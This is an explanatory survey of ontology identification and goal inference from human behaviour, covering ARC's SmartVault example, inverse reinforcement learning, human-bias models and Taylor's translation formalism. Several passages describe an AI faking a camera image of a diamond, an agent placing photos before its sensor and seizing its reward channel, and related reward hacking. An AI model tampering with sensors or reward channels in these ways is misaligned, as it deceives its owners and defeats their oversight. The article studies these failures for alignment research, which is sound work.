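# Ontology identification in learning human values from behaviour

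## Learning goals from behaviour, and what an ontology is

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a person's concepts correspond to in an artificial agent's model of the world, so that the agent can pursue a goal the person holds in those concepts. For example, an AI might run the locks and alarms of a vault built to hold a diamond, which the owner sees only through a camera. In situation (a), the diamond is there and the camera shows it. In situation (b), the diamond is gone and the camera shows an empty stand. In situation (c), the diamond is gone but the camera shows a fake picture of it. The AI's model contains all three situations, while the owner has only two concepts, "diamond here" and "diamond gone", and wants the first. To guard the diamond, the AI must count only (a) as "diamond here". But if the owner has only ever dealt with an accurate camera, everything the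 owner has done and said fits equally well with counting both (a) and (c) as "diamond here", because the picture is the same in both. An AI that classifies the situations this second way can reach its goal by faking the picture.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) told a longer version of this story, called SmartVault, in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Their AI searches through possible sequences of actions, predicts what the camera would show after each, and carries out the one whose predicted video human judges prefer. Some sequences are too complicated for any judge to follow, and one of those may swap the diamond for a fake. They argue that the AI's model must somehow represent the swap, since otherwise it could hardly predict what a doctored camera would show. More cameras would help for a while, but they did not want to rely on that, partly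 because a capable enough system might get round any number of sensors, and partly because an owner who has to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the security system is already in a bad position.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

People can rarely write down everything they want, so much research has machines infer goals from what people do. This research usually describes the world as a set of states. At each step a person takes an action, which moves the world into a new state, often with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a score, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem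 of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

A machine could also skip the reward and copy the actions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a car that learns to turn right at one intersection because the expert did. Such a car has learned little about any other intersection, whereas a reward function can guide it on roads the expert never drove. However, the reward is ambiguous, since many reward functions can lead to the same best policy. For example, adding 100 to the score of every state leaves the best policy unchanged. If every score is zero, all policies are equally good, so a reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour.

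To get from actions back to rewards, the machine also needs an assumption about how people act on the rewards they have. Early work assumed perfect choice. People do not choose perfectly, and according to *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) the field moved quickly to a noisily rational model, often under the name Boltzmann rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · value)

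The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and then acting as well as possible, usually with later rewards discounted. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the probability of each action is its exp(β · value) divided by the sum of exp(β · value) over all available actions. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit the person takes only the best actions.

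A small example illustrates the rule. Each evening the owner either locks the vault or leaves it open. Thieves empty an open vault on 30% of nights and never get into a locked one. The machine starts by assigning equal probability to two reward functions. The first adds 10 if the owner finds the diamond there in the morning and subtracts 1 for the effort of locking. The second adds nothing for the diamond and also subtracts 1 for locking.

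| What the owner cares about | Value of locking | Value of leaving it open | Chance of locking at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and effort | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 88% |
| Effort only | −1 | 0 | 27% |

One evening the owner locks up. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each reward function is proportional to its old probability times the chance that an owner with that reward function would lock up. The probability that the owner cares about the diamond rises from 50% to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or about 77%. A second evening of locking up raises it to 91%.

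The answer depends heavily on β. Suppose the owner cares about the diamond but forgets to lock on the first evening. With β = 1, the probability of the correct hypothesis drops to 14%, and a few more evenings will correct the error. With β = 3, it drops to about 0.3%. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that overestimating β is especially harmful to reward inference.

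*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on earlier work that gives a respectable argument for the Boltzmann rule: it is the best way to choose for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and has limited effort to spend on finding the best one. But if the owner has two identical ways of locking the vault instead of one, the predicted chance of locking rises from 88% to 94%, though neither the danger nor the owner's wishes have changed. A more serious problem is that human mistakes follow patterns, and the rule treats them as noise. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the rule cannot explain what people do even when their reward is known, it cannot recover the right reward from their behaviour either.

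In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and a machine share one reward function that only the human knows. The machine aims to maximise the human's reward rather than adopting an estimate of it as its own, so both can do better when the human teaches and the machine learns actively.

In the vault calculation, somebody supplied both the 30% and the state "diamond there in the morning". This is normal practice. The main analysis in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for instance, holds the probabilities of moving from state to state fixed and treats the reward as unknown. The vault calculation gives a score of 10 to "diamond here", which is the owner's phrase, but it doesn't settle whether situation (c) earns the 10. As long as the camera is accurate, an owner who locks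 up to keep the diamond and an owner who locks up to keep a diamond on the screen will lock on the same evenings.

### World models and ontologies

A world model is whatever inside an agent lets it predict what will happen, including what its sensors will show. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a world model uses to describe the world. The word has an older use in philosophy, where it means the study of what reality is fundamentally like, as Pärnpuu (2016) notes in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. Computer scientists use it for the way a particular system represents reality, so two systems in the same room can have different ontologies.

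De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, used a simple world model with a finite list of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to some hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and the new state produces a sensor reading. The vault can be modelled this way, with two sensor readings, a picture of a diamond and a picture of an empty stand. The owner's model has two hidden states, each producing a different picture. The AI's model has three, and two of them, (a) and (c), produce the same picture.

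In the AI's model, (a) and (c) differ in how the vault got into that state and in what would happen next if someone walked in and reached for the diamond. The owner's reward function scores only two states, "diamond here" and "diamond gone". It gives no score to (a), (b) or (c) until someone decides which of the owner's states each belongs to.

Since the owner and the AI share the camera, the goal could be defined over its pictures instead of over hidden states. De Blanc noted that an agent's possible sensor readings stay the same however much its model changes, and that AIXI, an idealised agent defined by Marcus Hutter, already maximises a reward signal that arrives through its input channel. He rejected the approach because people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and any signal is only a proxy for those. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*,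 raised the same objection using an agent whose reward depends on smiling faces in its video feed. A capable agent of this kind will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. People could punish the agent whenever they catch it doing this, but Soares expected that to work only until the agent found a way to take control of the reward channel from them.

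He also gave a real example of a search process finding a solution nobody had in mind. Bird and Layzell ran a genetic search for an oscillating circuit, and it produced one that used the tracks on its own board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. In the vault example, a goal defined over pictures gives (a) and (c) the same score, so an AI with that goal will choose whichever is easier to bring about.

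### The diamond maximiser

So the goal has to refer to something behind the sensor readings. Human values are hard to define even for other humans, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wanted an example without that difficulty. In *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a website he started to explain topics in AI safety, he asked how to specify an agent that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond can be defined precisely as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky thought that two difficulties would remain even with this definition and an agent that had unlimited computing power and no rivals.

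He called one of them "unknown substrate", meaning that the programmers may not know what the world is ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may be made of something else. He called the other "unknown representation", meaning that the programmers may know what a diamond is but not where to find diamonds inside the agent's model. This second problem is severe for AIXI. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and it keeps those that predict its sensor readings well. Programmers can interpret a program's output, because the output is a prediction of what the webcam will send. The program may also contain a model of the room that is accurate to the atom, but there is no general rule for getting from the program's workings to a number of diamonds.

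One solution is to fix the representation in advance. Suppose the programmers know the classical physics of 1900 and nothing later, and build an agent that models the universe only as a collection of classical atoms. Its model represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds with. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects. The programmers also supply a rule that connects each universe the agent considers to the pictures from the webcam. They now know exactly where the diamonds are in the model, so unknown representation is no longer a problem.

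Then the agent meets the results of quantum experiments. A sensible physicist would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would go on counting diamonds much as before. This agent cannot, because none of its hypotheses includes nuclei. It has to explain the evidence with classical atoms, and the simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. The agent accepts this explanation, stops working on the diamonds its makers had in mind, and tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the computer. Yudkowsky did not claim to know what it would then do.

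Yudkowsky pointed out that an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes and is indifferent to what happens in them. Better physics would therefore not fix the problem, because the agent in effect cares only about carbon that is a basic ingredient of the world, and our world has none. Its makers wanted the goal to attach itself to the new description of carbon when the old one failed. Yudkowsky called this utility rebinding, and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. Even a good formula would leave some judgement calls. For example, physics alone cannot settle whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, still counts as carbon for the agent's goal.

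New physics is a dramatic example of the problem, but probably not the usual one. Yudkowsky expected a realistic agent to run into the problem much sooner, when it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds while its physics stayed the same. Such an agent would not track every atom. It would think about an aeroplane in terms of wings for one purpose and atoms for another, and a goal stated at one level would have to still apply when the other levels changed. Similarly, in the vault example, everyone concerned can agree about what a diamond is and what it is made of, and the AI can still misclassify (c).

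A commenter under the article thought the whole problem was an artefact of the example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition by hand in a fixed model of the world, which is a dead end anyway. An AI that has learned from experience what "programmer" means can keep using the same learning process when its physics changes, and its idea of what the word refers to will probably adjust along with its other beliefs. This is a good argument against worrying about hand-written definitions, but it is less reassuring about learned ones. If an AI learned "diamond here" from the owner's reactions to (a) and (b), it is still open whether (c) falls under what it learned. The commenter agreed that there is some real problem in getting agents to care about things in the world, but thought this was a very strange way to describe it.

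### Where the problem comes from

De Blanc wrote his paper at the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). He used the term "ontological crisis" for what happens when an agent replaces its model with a better one and its utility function, which was defined over the states of the old model, no longer applies. His example was an agent that aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature in terms of moving atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, that model may contain no atoms. He offered a first method for matching the states of two small models, which he admitted was ad hoc, and hoped that others would do better. Christiano and colleagues call his paper the first write-up of the problem they know of.

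In a section of his 2015 report titled "Ontology Identification", Soares changed the question slightly. De Blanc's agent has to carry its own goal over to a new model of the world. Soares wanted to measure how well any agent had achieved a goal about atoms, given a world described as a computer program with a record of observations and actions. This requires finding the atoms in the program, and he warned that the match might be convoluted and full of edge cases. Yudkowsky's article was on Arbital by 2016, when Pärnpuu wrote a philosophy thesis about the problem at the University of Tartu. Pärnpuu thought the problem had no practical importance yet, because programmers either designed a system's representation of the world themselves or stayed involved enough to intervene by hand.

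That excuse is weaker when the representation is learned in training. ARC's December 2021 report is about models of this kind and the wider problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means training a model to report facts about the world that it represents internally but its sensors do not show. Christiano and colleagues reserved the name "ontology identification" for the special case where the model predicts by inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the hard part is finding the correspondence. They set aside borderline cases like carbon-14 and wanted first to get correct answers in cases that are clear on any definition, such as whether a thief has taken a diamond. They wrote that ontology identification might be 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK, or 5%.

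They also wrote that the examples from physics were useful illustrations, such as an AI that represents the world as atoms while people think in solid objects, but they did not consider a mismatch that deep very likely. A model might instead work at a higher level than people do, forecasting events from sociological principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs or desires. They worried most about a messier mismatch, in which nobody would recognise the model's internal workings as abstractions of any kind. In the large language models of 2021, they saw some structure that people could recognise and a good deal that people could not. They allowed that such models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had not yet found.

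## What a good model of human planning and knowledge provides

The owner of the vault sometimes forgets to lock it, and the Boltzmann rule can only treat this as noise. A better human model would include the forgetting and any false beliefs the owner has about thieves. IRL needs some human model, but Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the model will always be somewhat wrong. A complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, behavioural psychology and artificial intelligence. Without further assumptions, a machine cannot learn both the human model and the reward from behaviour.

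### Why behaviour does not separate goals from planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) divides a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, the paper assumes that the machine is given the whole policy and the whole environment. It can therefore predict everything the person will do, and further observation would add no information.

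Even then, every reward function is compatible with the policy. Take any R, and let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Suppose the owner locks the vault on ordinary evenings and leaves it open when tired. Each pair in this table produces exactly that behaviour:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What an AI maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 10 for the diamond, −1 for locking | Plans well but forgets to lock when tired | Lock every evening |
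| Greedy | 1 for doing exactly what the owner does, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Copy the owner, including the forgetting |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for doing exactly what the owner does, otherwise 0 | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Lock only when the owner is tired |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns the owner's policy whatever the reward | Nothing in particular |
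| Negated | −10 for the diamond, 1 for locking | Does what the forgetful planner would do for the opposite reward | Get rid of the diamond |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent pairs degenerate. The other ambiguities of IRL are milder. They either do no harm or can be settled by watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. If the person is irrational, watching them in more environments may not help, because a suitable planner can account for whatever they do there.

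A wrong choice can lead to high regret, which is the difference between the reward a policy collects and the reward the best policy would have collected. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Mindermann and Armstrong showed that for any policy the AI might follow, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. They compared their result to Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

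Preferring the simplest explanation, the usual way to resolve this kind of ambiguity, does not rule out the indifferent planner. Mindermann and Armstrong showed that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. They measured the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Running a compatible planner on its reward gives the policy, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. A few more lines of code also turn a program for the policy into a program for any of the degenerate pairs. For the indifferent pair, these lines define a planner that ignores its input and returns the policy, and set the reward to zero.

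The negated pair differs from the sensible pair by two minus signs, so the pairs are about equally complex. A machine that relies on simplicity therefore cannot infer that the owner wants to keep the diamond rather than lose it.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the sensible pair. Mindermann and Armstrong assumed a language that needs only short programs for basic operations, such as changing a sign or finding the largest number in a list. They also conjectured that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would favour the wrong answer. Their main evidence was that a sensible pair must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods,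 and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but it matters little because the negated pair already shows that simplicity is not enough.

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong concluded from this that people must share assumptions about rewards and rationality that don't come from observation. They called these normative assumptions, and hoped that a machine would need only a few of them to infer the rest from data.

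### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote the ELK report, had already argued that unlimited data would not solve the problem. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), he imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem, because real machines have far less data and computing power, and considered it wide open.

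The difficulty comes from wanting the machine to do better than the expert it learns from. If it only has to match the expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always an improvement, and a perfect one gives perfect imitation. To do better, the machine has to identify which parts of the expert's behaviour are mistakes and leave them out. IRL therefore depends mostly on its model of mistakes, although researchers often add that model as an afterthought. Ordinary machine learning does not provide it, because it selects models for their accuracy, and a model can predict a decision accurately without classifying it as good or bad.

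Christiano agreed that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubted that there is a clean answer to what people are trying to achieve, apart from their mistakes. The most principled answer to what the human brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people want a machine to pursue for them. More cognitive science might solve the problem, but he thought it more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

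A model with the wrong goal can also predict behaviour very well. *Model mis-specification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A system that has identified the real goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere in its model could bring it below 99%. The real goal might still predict finer details better, because it also explains how the person goes about the task. Steinhardt and Evans took this possibility seriously, but noted that linguists had similarly expected language models with grammatical structure to predict text better than models without it, and the models without it did better.

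### Building in mistakes and false beliefs

If researchers know which mistakes people make, they can build them into the human model by hand. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for inconsistency over time. It models the inconsistency with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where a larger k means more impatience. A person who discounts this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A naive planner does not foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated planner plans around it.

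"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" simulates people walking through a grid of streets to get something to eat. One person takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. This person may be a naive planner who wanted the cafe but gave in to temptation. Another reaches the cafe by a long detour. This person may be a sophisticated planner avoiding the donuts, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed. The program computes the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the route.

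In one test, a person chose donuts twice and the cafe once. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the person preferred donuts. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 human judges also thought so. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may well have been evenly split. Another experiment provides better support. People saw a single route and wrote their own explanations of it, and the three most common kinds were also the three that the program scored highest. However, agreement with human judges is an imperfect test, and Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a different standard.

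The choice of human model can change what a program infers about a person's values. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman called Alice who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a program that assumed noisy rationality assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A program that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned this a high probability.

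False beliefs have a similar effect. In the vault example, suppose the owner thinks that thieves empty an open vault on only 3% of nights, when the true figure is 30%. An owner who wants the diamond will then value leaving the vault open at 0.97 × 10 = 9.7 and locking it at 9, and will probably leave it open. If the machine models the owner as knowing the true figure, seeing the vault left open once lowers its probability that the owner cares about the diamond from 50% to 14%. If it models the owner's actual belief, the probability falls only to 48%.

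*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a way to learn such beliefs from behaviour. It assumes that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, but calculate the value of each action from their own idea of how the world works. The method first uses people's actions in tasks with known rewards to find the beliefs that make those actions most likely. It then uses these beliefs to infer what people want in new tasks. The method needs several known tasks because, with only one, it could explain any action as the result of a belief that the action leads straight to the goal.

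Reddy and colleagues tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then added an assistant that used each key press to work out where the player expected the lander to go, and chose the action that would take it there. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed less. Their agreement with the statement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

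This is good evidence that a model of false beliefs can help real people, although the study was small and the beliefs were simple. In the continuous tasks, the model of a player's beliefs had at most seven adjustable numbers. Reddy and colleagues also relied on known rewards. In a simulated navigation task, a rival method for learning beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than theirs, as one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's result.

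### Learning the mistakes from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, and a wrong guess about which bias is at work can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A machine that looked for hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

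Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner with a neural network. Because of the impossibility result, they had to make some assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that the machine knows the person's reward in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal. To apply the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then fitted it to the person's behaviour.

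The experiment used simulated people, who moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or penalty. Some planned optimally, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time, and each kind also had a noisy version. The machine received 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the reward the machine had inferred, and measured how much of the maximum true reward this plan collected.

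| How the machine modelled the person | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed optimal planning | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, with known rewards for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner, with no known rewards and no optimal start | 2.6% |

The last row shows the impossibility result in practice. Without known rewards or a bias towards good planning, the machine learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted. With either, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong planner.

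But the neural network also introduced error. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planning algorithm reached 98.1%, while the network trained on known rewards reached 86.9%. The exact algorithm also did better on naive planners, by 96.1% to 91.1%, even though it had no model of their bias. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages suggest a more mixed picture, since the exact algorithm reached only 71.9% over all the simulated people and so must have done badly on some of them. Better networks could reduce this loss, but they would not remove the need for the assumptions.

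### How errors in the human model affect the reward

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) first proves that it can. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed human model and any set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible value. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of exactly those actions that appear in the data. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit a particular dataset in this way.

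They then proved a more useful result for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, between the person's real action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this error halves the limit on the squared error in the reward. This limit holds if the logarithm of each action's probability is a concave function of the numbers that define the reward, curving downwards at least as strongly as the constant c requires. Roughly, if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Many natural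 biases seem to satisfy the condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates it.

Experiments tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, with simulated biases and data from 10 human players. The tests on human data started with a model of near-optimal play and moved it step by step towards how people actually played. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model improved, and no small error in the model made the inferred reward badly wrong.

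This is encouraging for work on better human models, but the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The proofs also assume that the data and the correct human model together pick out exactly one reward, so they don't address the ambiguity that Mindermann and Armstrong described. The errors Hong and colleagues studied all concern how people choose between known actions. Steinhardt and Evans pointed out that a machine that learns from videos must also determine what counts as an action. For example, if someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, the machine must determine whether the blow reveals anything about the pilot's values.

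### Predicting choices with Centaur

Most of these experiments used small artificial tasks, but models of human choice have since become much more general. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues presented what they called a foundation model of human cognition. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of data from psychological experiments. They wanted a single model that could predict and simulate human behaviour in every domain.

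*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, accepts that Centaur does remarkably well on the "cognitive decathlon", a benchmark that Binz and colleagues introduced to measure how well models predict human behaviour. It also grants that Centaur seems to predict the decisions of some participants in the test data well. Binz and colleagues regard Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they think reproducing human behaviour indicates some similarity to the mechanisms behind it. The critique disagrees about what Centaur's performance shows, and raises several theoretical concerns about the model.

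Goal inference would remain difficult whichever side is right. If Centaur could predict every choice anyone would ever make, it would amount to the table that Christiano gave his imaginary machine. Evans and colleagues noted that a model could accurately predict the behaviour of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit, and still miss what the person values. Centaur might predict equally well what the smoker says about wanting to quit, but someone would still have to decide whether the smoker's words or behaviour are the better guide. Researchers could also look for goals in Centaur's internal workings. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, because it covers only inference from behaviour, but there is no particular reason that training a model to predict choices would make it represent goals separately from mistakes.

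### What the AI has if all of this succeeds

Suppose someone finds the right normative assumptions anyway, and the AI in the vault acquires a complete and correct human model. In this model, the owner thinks in terms of "diamond here" and "diamond gone", trusts the camera, underestimates thieves and forgets to lock up when tired. The owner also assigns a value of 10 to "diamond here" and subtracts 1 for locking up.

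The AI can even know about preferences that a person has never acted on. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things as means to others, so a machine can infer some of their values from others. For example, he has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but anyone who knows that he values his health can tell that he would not want one there. He leaves open what a machine should do when a preference rests on a false belief, such as when someone smokes only because they think it is harmless. We will suppose that the AI also has the right answer to that question.

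An AI with this knowledge could be very helpful. It would lock the vault on evenings when the owner forgets or wrongly thinks that locking is not worth the effort. But its own model of the world contains the three situations (a), (b) and (c), the last with the fake picture. It knows that "diamond here" is worth 10, but it still has to find out which of the three situations count as "diamond here".

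Its knowledge of the owner's beliefs does not settle this. The human model correctly predicts that in (c) the owner will look at the screen and believe "diamond here", but it does not determine whether that belief is false. Evans and colleagues could call a belief about the noodle shop false because the simulated person and the program both described the shop as open or closed. Reddy and colleagues could compare the physics the players assumed with the real physics because both described the lander by its position, speed and angle. In the vault, the AI can call the owner's belief in (c) a mistake only if it has already matched (c) with "diamond gone". To do that, it needs a translation map from its own model to the owner's, which the human model does not include.

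## Translating an inferred goal into the AI's world model

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, modelled what an AI would have to do with a goal it had inferred from a person's behaviour. She expected the details to be wrong, but offered the model as the most concrete picture of value learning she could give. Its main merit is that it separates the person's goal, the planner and the translation map.

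### Taylor's formalism

Taylor represented a person's values as a utility function, which gives every possible history of the world a number between 0 and 1. A history is a list of states from some ontology, so someone must choose that ontology before an AI can learn a utility function. The two obvious candidates are the person's ontology and the AI's.

Her model has hidden states and observations, like de Blanc's. The person and the AI have the same possible actions and the same possible observations, such as the two camera pictures in the vault. Everything else can differ: which states exist, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and how likely each state is to produce each observation.

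Taylor wrote Ω_H for the set of histories in the human's ontology and Ω_AI for the set in the AI's. The person's utility function is then

U_H: Ω_H → [0,1]

which means that U_H takes a history in the human's ontology and returns a number from 0 to 1. If the vault only has to survive one evening, a history is a single state. Leaving out the effort of locking up, U_H is 1 for "diamond here" and 0 for "diamond gone".

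The AI starts out knowing neither U_H nor Ω_H. It assigns a probability to each combination of the two, watches what the person does and sees, and uses a planner to update those probabilities. Even if this goes perfectly, the AI still cannot score its own predictions, because they are histories in Ω_AI and U_H only accepts histories in Ω_H. The translation map fills this gap:

φ: Ω_AI → ΔΩ_H

The symbol Δ stands for probability distributions, so φ takes a history in the AI's ontology and returns a probability for each history in the human's. For one way to construct such a map, Taylor pointed to the paper by de Blanc. Given φ, the AI's own utility function is

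U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

Here ω is a history in the AI's ontology. The AI scores each possible translation of ω with U_H, and E is the average of these scores, weighted by probability. Suppose thieves saw the diamond in two and leave one half on the stand. If φ translates this as "diamond here" with probability 0.6 and "diamond gone" with probability 0.4, then U_AI is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The AI can now predict the results of its plans in its own ontology and choose the plan with the highest expected U_AI.

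Taylor found it more intuitive to translate single states than whole histories, but did not expect the choice to matter much. It could matter if an owner wants the diamond their grandmother left them and would not accept a perfect replacement, because the two diamonds differ only in their histories.

Taylor's formalism simplifies by giving each ontology a single level of description, although she expected both people and AIs to use several. Christiano, commenting on her post, doubted that adding more levels would be enough. He wrote that facts about his dog depend on the underlying physics but nobody thinks of them as summaries of physics, and that he would be extremely surprised if all complex human beliefs were summaries of a lower level. The formalism also assumes that the AI already knows which actions and observations are the person's. In practice, the AI would first have to find the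 person in its own model. *The AI is the model*, an essay on value learning, gives the example of an AI that looks at a collection of atoms and has to recognise someone who wants to go to the gym. No single level of abstraction is the correct one for doing this.

### Three ways to plan

Taylor considered three ways an AI could use what it had inferred. The first is to imitate the person by predicting what they would do and doing the same. This requires no translation, because the AI only has to match actions to observations, and the person and the AI share both. But the AI will do no better than the person. In the vault example, it will leave the vault unlocked on evenings when the owner would have forgotten to lock it. Taylor thought imitation was mainly useful as part of other designs.

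Alternatively, the AI could look for the plan that seems best in the human's ontology. It would predict each plan's results with the person's world model and score them with U_H, so again it would not need φ. Such an AI can still search better than the person. Taylor's example was Boolean satisfiability, which means setting many true-or-false variables so that a long list of conditions all hold. Someone who cannot find a solution can often check one, and this kind of AI could find a solution that is correct according to the person's own model.

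However, an AI that plans with the human's model gives up its own better predictions. The owner who underestimates thieves values leaving the vault open at 9.7 and locking it at 9. If the owner follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, they will lock the vault on about one evening in three. An AI that plans perfectly with the owner's model will never lock it, so the diamond would be safer with the owner in charge.

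The third way is translation, in which the AI predicts with its own model, applies φ and maximises U_AI. This uses everything the AI knows, but the result depends entirely on φ, which Taylor argued would have to be very powerful and reliable.

Christiano preferred imitation. He argued that the first two methods work well only if people can produce world models as good as the AI's. If they can, they can probably produce plans as good as the AI's too, so imitation would be enough. He was much more optimistic about getting people to that point than about translation.

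In reply, Taylor suggested a compromise in which the AI might plan in the human's ontology and take account of its own predictions, but not use its internal representation of the world. She did not work this out in detail. In one version, the AI would predict what the owner will observe, and the owner's model would infer the state from those observations. This corrects the false belief about thieves, because the AI can predict that the camera will show an empty stand after 30% of the nights when the vault is open. It does not solve the problem of the fake picture, because the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond, and the owner's model infers "diamond here". This version therefore behaves as though φ translated (c) as "diamond here", much like the component that ARC calls a human simulator.

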